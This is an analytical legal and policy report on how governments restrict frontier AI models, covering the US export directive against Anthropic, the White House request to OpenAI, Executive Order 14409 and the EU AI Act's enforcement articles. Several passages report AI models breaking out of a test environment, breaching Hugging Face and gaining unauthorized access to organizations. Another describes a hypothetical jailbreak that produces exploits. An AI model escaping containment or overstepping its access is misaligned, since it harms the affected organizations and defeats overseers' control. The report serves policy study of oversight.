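The leading case on security decisions is *Ralls v. CFIUS*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2014. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop building, and President Obama then ordered it to sell. Although the law barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls could challenge the procedure, and that the government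 had to notify the company of the action, show it the unclassified evidence behind the decision and give it a chance to rebut that evidence.

| What *Ralls* requires | The position on June 12 | The position by June 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the action | Officials warned Anthropic by phone, and Lutnick's letter named the models and the license requirement | Complete |
| The unclassified evidence | Officials described the finding verbally, and Anthropic had to infer which report they meant | Anthropic had reviewed evidence with Amazon and the government |
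| A chance to rebut it | Amodei argued on three calls about evidence he had not seen | Two weeks of technical talks |

Commerce's case is weakest on the second requirement. Amazon is a private company, and Anthropic was able to give a copy of its report to an outside expert, so it is hard to see why officials couldn't have named the report. *The Off Switch*, a commentary by the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, objects that Anthropic had no formal findings to contest and no opportunity to fix the problem. The commentary is wrong that there was no written order, since Lutnick sent a letter, but the letter contained no findings.

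The government would have relied on urgency. Courts let officials act first and hold a hearing afterwards if delay would be dangerous, as when inspectors seize spoiled food. Urgency would probably excuse acting without a hearing for the first few days, especially since talks began the following Monday. It is a weak justification for withholding the name of a report, because giving the name takes no time.

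A challenger must first show that it lost a protected interest. Ralls could point to the companies and land rights it had bought. Anthropic kept its models and formally lost only the freedom to provide them to foreigners. The Supreme Court said in 1933 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Anthropic could answer that the directive also disrupted its contracts inside the United States, and that Lutnick confirmed on the phone that the goal was a complete takedown.

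Legion's claim would have been weaker. It said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, and a contractual right is a kind of property. But in *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, even though they might have to move. The government had acted against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly. Anthropic's customers were in much the same position as the residents.

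*Ralls* doesn't entitle anyone to classified evidence. A judge can read it without the challenger present, which protects intelligence sources but prevents the challenger from pointing out mistakes. This is a serious loss when the evidence is a safety finding, because the developer's engineers would spot technical errors that a judge would miss, such as a test run with the wrong safeguard settings. If the NSA's "proof" was classified, Anthropic might never have seen it, even if it had sued and won.

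Winning would also have brought Anthropic less than it needed. The D.C. Circuit sent Ralls's case back so that the company could see the unclassified evidence and reply to it, but did not return its wind farms. After taking those steps, an agency can reach the same decision again.

### Is using a model speech?

A restriction can also be challenged under the First Amendment, on the argument that restricting access to a model restricts speech. The same question arose over export controls in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a license to publish it abroad.

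Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his encryption program without a government license. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him. It held that source code can be speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. It also held that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The panel found that the system gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection. But the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The government then relaxed its rules, and no final ruling followed.

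In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected. Four years earlier, however, a judge in Washington had upheld a ban on exporting a disk of encryption code, although the same code could be freely exported as a printed book. The judge reasoned that the government cared about what the disk could do, not what it expressed.

The June letter had some of the faults that troubled the *Bernstein* panel, since it set no standard for granting a license and applicants could expect little help from a court. But a model's weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because programmers read source code and nobody reads weights. A developer would do better to rely on the model's answers, and could argue that it shapes them through training much as an editor shapes a magazine. However, no person at the company chooses or even sees a given answer. In 2025,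 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's death, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

Users' rights may be a sounder basis for a challenge. Americans have a right to receive information, and in 1965 the Supreme Court relied on it to strike down a law that required people to ask the post office to deliver communist mail from abroad. A lawyer who drafts a brief with Legion's software is also plainly producing speech. Harvard Law Review points out that export and sanctions law already reflects First Amendment values in its exceptions for published technology and informational materials, which suggests that Congress and BIS saw the problem.

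Even if using a model is speech, the government can restrict it for a good enough reason. Courts are strictest with rules that single out speech for its content. For other rules, they apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important government interest and a measure that doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. A challenger would argue that Commerce acted because Fable 5's answers contained information about security flaws. Commerce would argue that it restricted Fable 5 as a hacking tool, regardless of the ideas it expressed.

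*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) suggests how a court would weigh the security claim. Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or see it shut down in the United States. The Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the law restricted speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it unanimously. The Court accepted that China might use the data of about 170 million American users for spying, although much of the evidence was predictive. It did not require the government to choose the least restrictive measure. It relied only on the public record, not on the classified evidence the government had filed.

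Commerce could make a similar prediction about foreign military intelligence and Fable 5. But in *TikTok* the justices deferred to Congress's judgment about a company under an adversary's control, made after years of concern by two administrations. The law gave the company 270 days and a way to comply. Lutnick acted against an American company within about a day of learning of the bypass, and gave no facts. To prevent hacking, he also barred foreigners from using the model for anything, including translation and homework. A court would probably defer to him less, though perhaps still enough for him to win if he produced a credible technical assessment.

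### Two rulings on the Pentagon's blacklist

Two courts ruled on another security measure against Anthropic, the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk. Neither had to assess a technical result like Amazon's, because the dispute was about Anthropic's refusal to allow certain military uses of Claude, not about misuse or failed safeguards.

Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had used two laws. It filed one in a federal district court in California. It filed the other directly in the appeals court in Washington, and that case concerned a law on supply-chain risks in government purchasing, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* explains.

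Anthropic won its challenge to its supply chain risk designation in California on August 27, 2026. The judge found that the designation was not based on a credible threat and was retaliation for the company's public criticism of the government's position in contract talks, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) quotes the judge as calling it "unlawful retaliation".

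But on September 25 a divided D.C. Circuit panel ruled against Anthropic, holding that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to keep Claude out of its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

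The two decisions suggest different degrees of deference to the government, though they don't strictly contradict each other because the courts applied different laws. The California judge looked for a believable threat behind the security label and found none, while the Washington majority accepted the Pentagon's security concerns as a justification. If a restriction rested on a safety finding, a judge who took the California approach might ask whether a bypass had really reached the model's dangerous abilities. A more deferential judge might accept officials' word that it could.

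The court where Legion sued must follow the D.C. Circuit's decisions but not the California ruling. As a San Jose company, Legion could probably have filed in northern California instead. Another challenger able to file in either place would now have good reason to choose northern California.

Retaliation would be harder to prove against Commerce than it was against the Pentagon. A company has to show that the government acted because of its protected speech, and it generally loses if officials would have done the same anyway. In the Pentagon case, the designation followed Anthropic's criticism and the contract dispute. In June, a real bypass and a warning from Amazon's chief executive came between the dispute and the order, and Commerce could point to both as its reason. Hegseth's celebration on X would be useful evidence of hostility, but he ran a different department. To connect that hostility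 to Commerce's order, a plaintiff would need officials' internal messages, and a court fight over those messages alone could easily take longer than the eighteen days the controls were in force.

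## What happens when restrictions are requested rather than ordered?

Two weeks after Anthropic received its letter, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Such a request gives a court much less to review than the letter did. The policy behind these requests is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic.

### What the executive order says

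In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for AI models and a voluntary framework for reviewing them before release. Treasury, the NSA and CISA were to lead the work. Commerce had only a consulting role, through NIST.

A model that reaches the benchmark's threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model whose main danger is that it could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify.

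Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The order counts the 30 days back from the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though press accounts often describe them as a window before public release. If those partners get the model before the public does, the public could wait much longer than 30 days. The order sets no deadline for officials to reach a conclusion and doesn't specify what happens if they find a problem.

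An earlier draft included a longer window, with officials requesting access up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

Under the order's best-known clause, nothing in the section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing or preclearance. This is narrower than a ban on licensing because it takes away no existing power, and another section preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. The June 12 letter relied on export control law, so it didn't violate the order, although the Center for American Progress calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of it.

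Just Security was too optimistic when it argued that the administration could not lawfully have required licenses without a supporting statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped any attempt. Commerce found a statute to cite for its controls on Anthropic, and no judge ruled on it before the controls ended. Officials didn't need to cite a statute for OpenAI.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met White House officials in early June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company knew it might have to release the model in stages but did not expect the government to approve customers one by one.

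The request came from the White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) says it was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Accounts of the request don't mention a jailbreak, so officials seem to have acted on the model's capability alone.

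Lutnick spoke to Altman on June 24. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware relays a blunter version, in which he warned Altman not to release it publicly without approval from government agencies. Altman told his staff about the limited release the same day. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information.

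On June 26 OpenAI released three versions of the model, Sol (the most capable), Terra and Luna, to about 20 companies. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that, according to the company, it sent the government names and received feedback.

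These descriptions differ on who decided which customers could buy the product. OpenAI did if officials merely received a list of names, but the government did if officials approved each one. Altman's memo supports the second reading, and Axios also reported that the government had approved the companies. It is unclear whether officials turned anyone down.

### OpenAI's own threshold

OpenAI said Sol had not crossed the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for rating dangerous capabilities. In the models' system card, OpenAI rated all three versions "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but it did not produce a complete working exploit by itself.

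OpenAI set this threshold and ran the evaluation, so the result can't settle how much risk the government should accept. Officials also seem to have judged Sol by how close it came to Mythos rather than by OpenAI's threshold. In OpenAI's own results on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while using about a third as many output tokens (the units of text a model produces). Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back, so officials had a reason to look closely at a comparable model, even one below OpenAI's top threshold.

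OpenAI also wrote that it chose stronger safeguards and a phased release partly because benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. But Altman posted on X that the limited preview was "bad news" and that the company had been planning an open launch. Without the request, OpenAI would probably have released the model to everyone on June 26.

The company complied but objected to the process. It did not want government control of access to become "the long-term default", because this keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and people defending computer systems. It agreed for the time being because it thought cooperation was the surest way to a broad release.

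Over the next two weeks CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Late on July 7 the company announced that it would launch the model publicly on July 9, which was 13 days after the preview began. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that Altman did not explain what the changes were. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the review made GPT-5.6 safer, and other developers can't learn from it what officials are likely to want.

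### The August framework

At the time of the GPT-5.6 request, officials were still writing the voluntary framework that the order called for. They finished it by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On August 4 the White House briefed several companies, including those three and Meta. The AI Now Institute says Microsoft and Nvidia also know the details. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

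The White House decided not to publish it. The order requires a classified benchmark, but it doesn't classify the framework. A White House official told Axios that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed people briefed on the text:

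- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition.
- Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials want it as close to launch-ready as possible.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.
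- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees have limited access to it.
- It excludes open models, and says that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release.

Even the participating companies may not know the exact wording. Axios' *Scoop* (September 9, 2026) reports that they were essentially relying on memory.

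Testing a launch-ready model shows officials something close to what customers will get, but it also puts the developer in a weak bargaining position. By then the company has spent most of what the model will cost and may have promised it to customers, so each week of delay is expensive. Strict limits on employees' access could also slow repairs, since engineers need to use a model to fix it.

A review just before launch also comes too late for some risks. Nolan describes how OpenAI's autonomous agents, working with an unreleased model, coordinated with one another and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's researchers traced the behavior back to early May. A 30-day limit on employee access would have covered it only if it fell within those 30 days. Axios reports that the framework also has no process for companies to tell the public about harm that models cause before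 release.

Excluding open models leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. A voluntary review could hardly have covered them anyway. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. American companies that publish their weights disagree about how the exclusion affects them. They avoid a possible month-long delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

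### Who gets in, and what happened in the autumn

Early access to a frontier model is valuable to a bank or software company, especially if its competitors have to wait. The Federation of American Scientists found no established criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organization does. Foreign governments don't know whether they can qualify. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

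Semafor reports a concern in the industry that companies that missed the briefing may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. Officials had told AI companies that they would hold a public event in August to promote the framework, but CBS News (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House still had not released the text. It remained unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. The question about sharing was practical because the administration had reportedly asked developers to withhold unreleased models from UK AISI, a request it later reversed.

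There is little public evidence of how officials applied the framework to models released in the autumn. Google's limited release of Gemini 4 Argon, for example, could have been the company's own choice, as Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview was in April. It could also have followed a private request, but there is no good public evidence that it did. When both the rules and the requests are private, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer limited a release out of caution or under pressure.

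### Is this licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together created a licensing system, although no single step did, because the government now sets the standards, influences who gets models early and decides when the public can have them. Critics on the right have reached a similar view. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Dean Ball, the former administration adviser, said the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos.

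Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a green light. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, and that any tests or meetings are voluntary.

This accurately describes the order's terms, which set no penalty for a developer that refuses to take part. It is harder to reconcile with the reports that Lutnick wanted agencies to have "approved" GPT-5.6 and that the government approved the model's first customers.

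| | Directive to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A letter citing export control law | Private conversations, with no published document |
| Reason given | Possible diversion to foreign military intelligence | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source |
| Penalty for ignoring it | Criminal and civil penalties | None stated |
| Who could use the model | Nobody, in practice | About 20 companies at first |
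| Published standard for lifting it | None | None |
| How it ended | Lutnick withdrew the controls in a letter | OpenAI announced a public launch, and a White House official denied that it had needed approval |

Whether a request amounts to licensing depends mostly on what happens to a company that refuses. The only example is Anthropic, which left its models online and got the export letter the same afternoon, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. OpenAI got its request less than two weeks later, while Fable 5 was still offline. The cabinet secretary who called Altman had signed Anthropic's letter, so he wouldn't have needed to mention Anthropic for Altman to understand the risk of refusing.

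The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic refused to withdraw a model that was already on sale and had a reported flaw, whereas officials asked OpenAI to delay one that customers didn't yet have. No developer is known to have refused a request to delay a release, so it is uncertain whether Commerce would respond with an order. The legal basis for such an order would also be doubtful, but that might not help the developer much, because a court could take months to rule and a developer can lose its lead over competitors in weeks.

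OpenAI had other reasons to agree. It had been talking to officials about the model since before the order against Anthropic, and it hoped to help shape the permanent process. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* points out that a company is harder to blame for a model's failures if the government took part in its release. A source familiar with the framework discussions told Axios that companies take part because they want to be in the government's "good graces". That could mean that they fear punishment, or that they hope for government contracts or a quicker review next time.

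Cooperation doesn't guarantee that a developer will avoid restrictions either. If Anthropic's account in the Miami Herald is right, the company had already taken most of the steps requested of developers under the framework before it launched Fable 5, and it still lost both models three days later.

On this evidence, the GPT-5.6 request worked much like a license requirement for one model. OpenAI waited until officials were satisfied, and it had good reason to think that ignoring them would harm the company. One known case is not enough to show that the whole system is a licensing regime, particularly since the framework's rules and most of its use are secret.

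### The case for asking

The administration prefers voluntary cooperation. In the order, Trump promises to work "collaboratively" with companies and rejects "overly burdensome regulation". Requests also have practical advantages over a licensing law, which Congress could take years to pass and which might contain technical thresholds that are out of date by the time it takes effect. Officials can make a request in a day, fit it to one model and drop it when they are satisfied.

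GPT-5.6 is a fairly good example. The public waited 13 days for a model that OpenAI rated High for cyber risk, and CAISI used the time to test it. Officials raised their concerns before the launch, so no business lost a product it already depended on, whereas Fable 5's users did. An informal process also lets engineers on both sides talk frankly about weaknesses that neither side would want to describe in a public filing. Altman objected to the limits in June, but in July he said government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next review to go more smoothly.

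The review of GPT-5.6 was quick, but the order doesn't require officials to be quick next time. Flexibility also lets them treat similar companies differently. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or holding back one company's model while a competitor with ties to the president's family releases its own. There is no evidence that either has happened, but an outsider would have trouble detecting such cases because the list of partners and the reasons for choosing them are secret.

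Private talks also make it hard to tell what the two sides are bargaining over. Smillie mentions press reports that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5 percent stake in the company. Altman said there were "a lot of inaccuracies". No public evidence connects the reported proposal to the release of GPT-5.6, but without a public record of the talks, the public can't rule out a connection.

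### What nobody can contest

A developer that thinks officials have misjudged its model has few specifics to dispute. It may not know the classified threshold or how its model scored, because the order tells officials to share assessments only "as appropriate". It has no right to a written finding, so it can't show that a tester used the wrong safeguard settings or compared the model with the wrong baseline. It can object in a meeting, but the people who hear the objection may be the ones who made the request. The order creates no appeal process and says it gives nobody a right enforceable in court. If officials kept a model for 45 days, the developer could not sue them for breaking the order's 30-day limit.

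The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal agencies, is of little help in challenging a request. ECRA's exemption from that law would not cover a request that didn't rely on ECRA, so in that respect a request is easier to challenge than the June directive. But the Administrative Procedure Act generally allows suits only over final agency action, meaning a completed decision with legal consequences. Government lawyers would reply that the request had no legal consequences because OpenAI was free to refuse.

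Courts sometimes treat a government request as an order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent booksellers lists of objectionable books, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. The Supreme Court held this to be unconstitutional censorship, even though the commission had no power to ban a book. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously allowed a suit against a New York official who had allegedly pressed insurers to stop doing business with a gun rights group. A developer could cite Lutnick's reported warning and the order against Anthropic as evidence of a similar threat. But both cases concerned attempts to suppress speech, so the developer would first have to persuade a court that restricting a model restricts speech.

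Customers would have even more trouble. If a hospital had wanted GPT-5.6 in June to check its own software for flaws but was not among the first 20 or so companies with access, there could have been several reasons. OpenAI might never have submitted the hospital's name, officials might have rejected it, or OpenAI might have planned to add it the following week. The hospital would have received no decision from the government and might not have been able to find out which of these had happened.

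To sue, the hospital would have to show that the government caused its loss. *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) suggests this would be hard. Social media users and two states sued, alleging that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts. OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release, which government lawyers could quote against the hospital.

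## How do the European Union and other jurisdictions link evidence to restrictions?

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state, sets out in Articles 90 to 94 who may issue an alert about a model, who may test it, and when the European Commission, the EU's executive, may remove it from the market. So far the Commission has confirmed using only its power to request information.

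The articles cover general-purpose AI models, which include every frontier model. The Act places the heaviest duties on providers of models "with systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs in this category. These providers must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission lists cyber offense among those risks, according to Fortune (2026), so a finding like Amazon's would fall within the procedure.

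Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, a month after Fable 5 came back. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the Commission's consolidated text of July 27 marks no changes to Articles 91, 92 or 93.

### From suspicion to recall

An alert needs the least evidence. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send a "qualified alert", with its facts and reasons, when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of members to agree. The Commission has recruited 60 experts, so an alert needs about 31 votes.

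In July 2025, MLex reported that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts for a year, until its own powers took effect. But nobody could send an alert for the first ten of those twelve months, because the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 1, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

Article 91 lets the Commission request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, even without an alert or a suspicion. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system, because the AI Office otherwise can't tell what a model can do.

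Article 92 allows the AI Office to test a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office may do this when the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert. The article sets no standard of proof for starting an evaluation.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedure, allows the Commission to request access to the weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, as well as every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. If it appoints outside experts, it must consider their ownership ties and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider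 may object to an expert in writing.

The Commission's strongest powers are in *Article 93*, which lets it request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with certain duties, such as keeping technical documentation
- mitigation of a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk"
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model

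Only a request for mitigation requires an evaluation and a serious concern. Read literally, the article lets the Commission recall a model on weaker evidence than it needs to request mitigation. The Act's recital on these powers doesn't settle whether the legislators meant this. But under EU law's general principle of proportionality, an authority must choose the least burdensome measure that would work, so a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall as for mitigation.

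The word "request" is also misleading, because providers can be penalized for refusing. Under *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a requested measure can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers in Europe can therefore look up the penalty in advance, while OpenAI did not know what would happen if it refused the White House in June.

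During a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office, a provider can also offer to reduce the risk. The Commission may then make the offer binding and declare the matter closed. Anthropic's promises in June served a similar purpose.

### The provider's right to answer

Article 94, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024), gives providers the rights in Article 18 of an older law on the safety of products such as toys and machinery. That law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), requires an authority to state the "exact grounds" for a measure and promptly tell the company what remedies it has. The authority must also give the company at least 10 working days to be heard before acting.

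In the June dispute, a 10-day period starting on the first working day after June 12 would have ended on June 26, the day Lutnick let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic would have kept both models online until then and would have known which report the government meant.

An authority may skip the hearing if the matter is too urgent, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. So European law also allows officials to act before a hearing, but they must still give their grounds.

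The implementing regulation adds a faster route. The Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be both an urgent risk of serious damage and a *prima facie* infringement of the Act, meaning one that appears likely at first sight. A provider that had tested its model properly and reduced the risks as the Act requires could therefore argue that a clever jailbreak was not an infringement.

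It could also argue that the power is invalid, because Articles 90 to 94 don't mention interim measures and the Commission created the power in a regulation that was supposed to settle the details of evaluations and fines. The Commission would presumably answer that a power to fine is of little use if a dangerous model stays on sale during the case. No court has ruled on this question.

Providers get more protection when the Commission wants to fine them. It must send them preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages. They can also see the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed. Normally, a few outside lawyers and technical experts working for the provider may read the Commission's file without redactions, so they could check the tests behind a safety finding. The right to see the file doesn't cover the Commission's or the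 panel's internal documents, and the regulation grants it only in proceedings about fines.

### The route to the EU courts

The Court of Justice of the European Union has unlimited jurisdiction over fines under the Act, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them, but it does not have this jurisdiction over restrictions. To challenge a restriction, a provider would have to use the ordinary procedure in the EU treaties and ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul it, normally within two months.

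The Commission might reply that a "request" is not a decision anyone can challenge, but that would be hard to maintain when ignoring one can lead to a fine of 3 percent of turnover. The harder problem for a provider is that, on technical questions, EU judges usually look for a manifest error and don't redo the assessment. They do check whether the evidence is accurate, complete and able to support the conclusion, which is still much more scrutiny than a challenger could expect under the American export statute.

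Suing doesn't suspend the measure. The provider must request a suspension separately and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and EU courts seldom accept lost revenue as irreparable. Customers are in a weaker position than the provider, because a company that challenges a decision addressed to someone else must usually show that the decision concerns it individually. A business in Legion's position probably couldn't show this.

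### A jailbreak report in Brussels

Suppose a security firm in Munich finds a prompt that makes a hosted American model write exploits its classifiers should block, and reports the prompt to the AI Office. The office has a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other providers' models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The panel might also take up the report and vote on an alert. The provider has no right to comment at this stage and may not know the report exists.

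The AI Office would then probably send the provider a request for information. It might ask how often the prompt works, what the model produces in response, and whether anyone has misused it. This would be the provider's first formal opportunity to answer, and it could include the kind of comparison with weaker models that Anthropic made in June. The provider would need to be careful with the numbers, because it can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers.

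If the answers were not enough, the office could evaluate the model. It could require the provider to give it access to the version with the original classifier, then rerun the prompts on harder tasks, with safeguards on and off. The provider could challenge an expert's independence or ask for more time, but it couldn't refuse access without risking a fine.

The office must then decide whether the results justify a measure. The Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's "high-impact capabilities", which are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If three such models share a dangerous ability, the Commission could find a systemic risk in all three. Anthropic's severity scale, by contrast, gives a score of zero to a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools. Whether other models have the same ability would still matter under the Act, since restricting only one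 of them might do too little good to be "appropriate".

The provider could now offer a new classifier as a binding commitment. If the Commission still wanted the model withdrawn, it would have to state its exact grounds and, unless the matter was urgent, give the provider at least 10 working days to reply. The withdrawal would apply only to the EU market, so users in Canada or Japan would keep their access.

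The AI Office may have too few staff to carry out the procedure. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. That is more than CAISI's whole staff, but the 40 also have to supervise providers, and a full evaluation of one disputed model could occupy many of them for weeks.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first requests to more than 30 companies on August 24, 2026, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP story. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

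Two incidents from the summer soon became the main test of the EU AI Act. In one, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations during testing. On September 11, a Commission spokesman said that under the Act the Commission could "in extreme cases" "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

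Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In a further round of questions in November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

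On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research activities and the models escaped during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The exemption would not help the provider in the Munich example much, because its model is already on sale.

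In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, want the Commission to go further and ask for the full sequence of powers, up to market removal and fines. They also object that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check those declarations. The Commission already has the legal power to do much of this, so it probably lacks mainly staff and experience.

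### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia and Malaysia restricted a model much faster, based on a different kind of evidence. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted many of the results publicly. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, and Malaysia blocked it the next day.

Officials didn't need a laboratory to show that the model could do this, since anyone could see the images. Researchers tried to establish the scale:

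| Who | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a European nonprofit | Classified about 20,000 Grok images from December 25 to January 1 | 53 percent showed people in minimal attire; about 2 percent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |
| Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher | Counted images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 sexualized images an hour |
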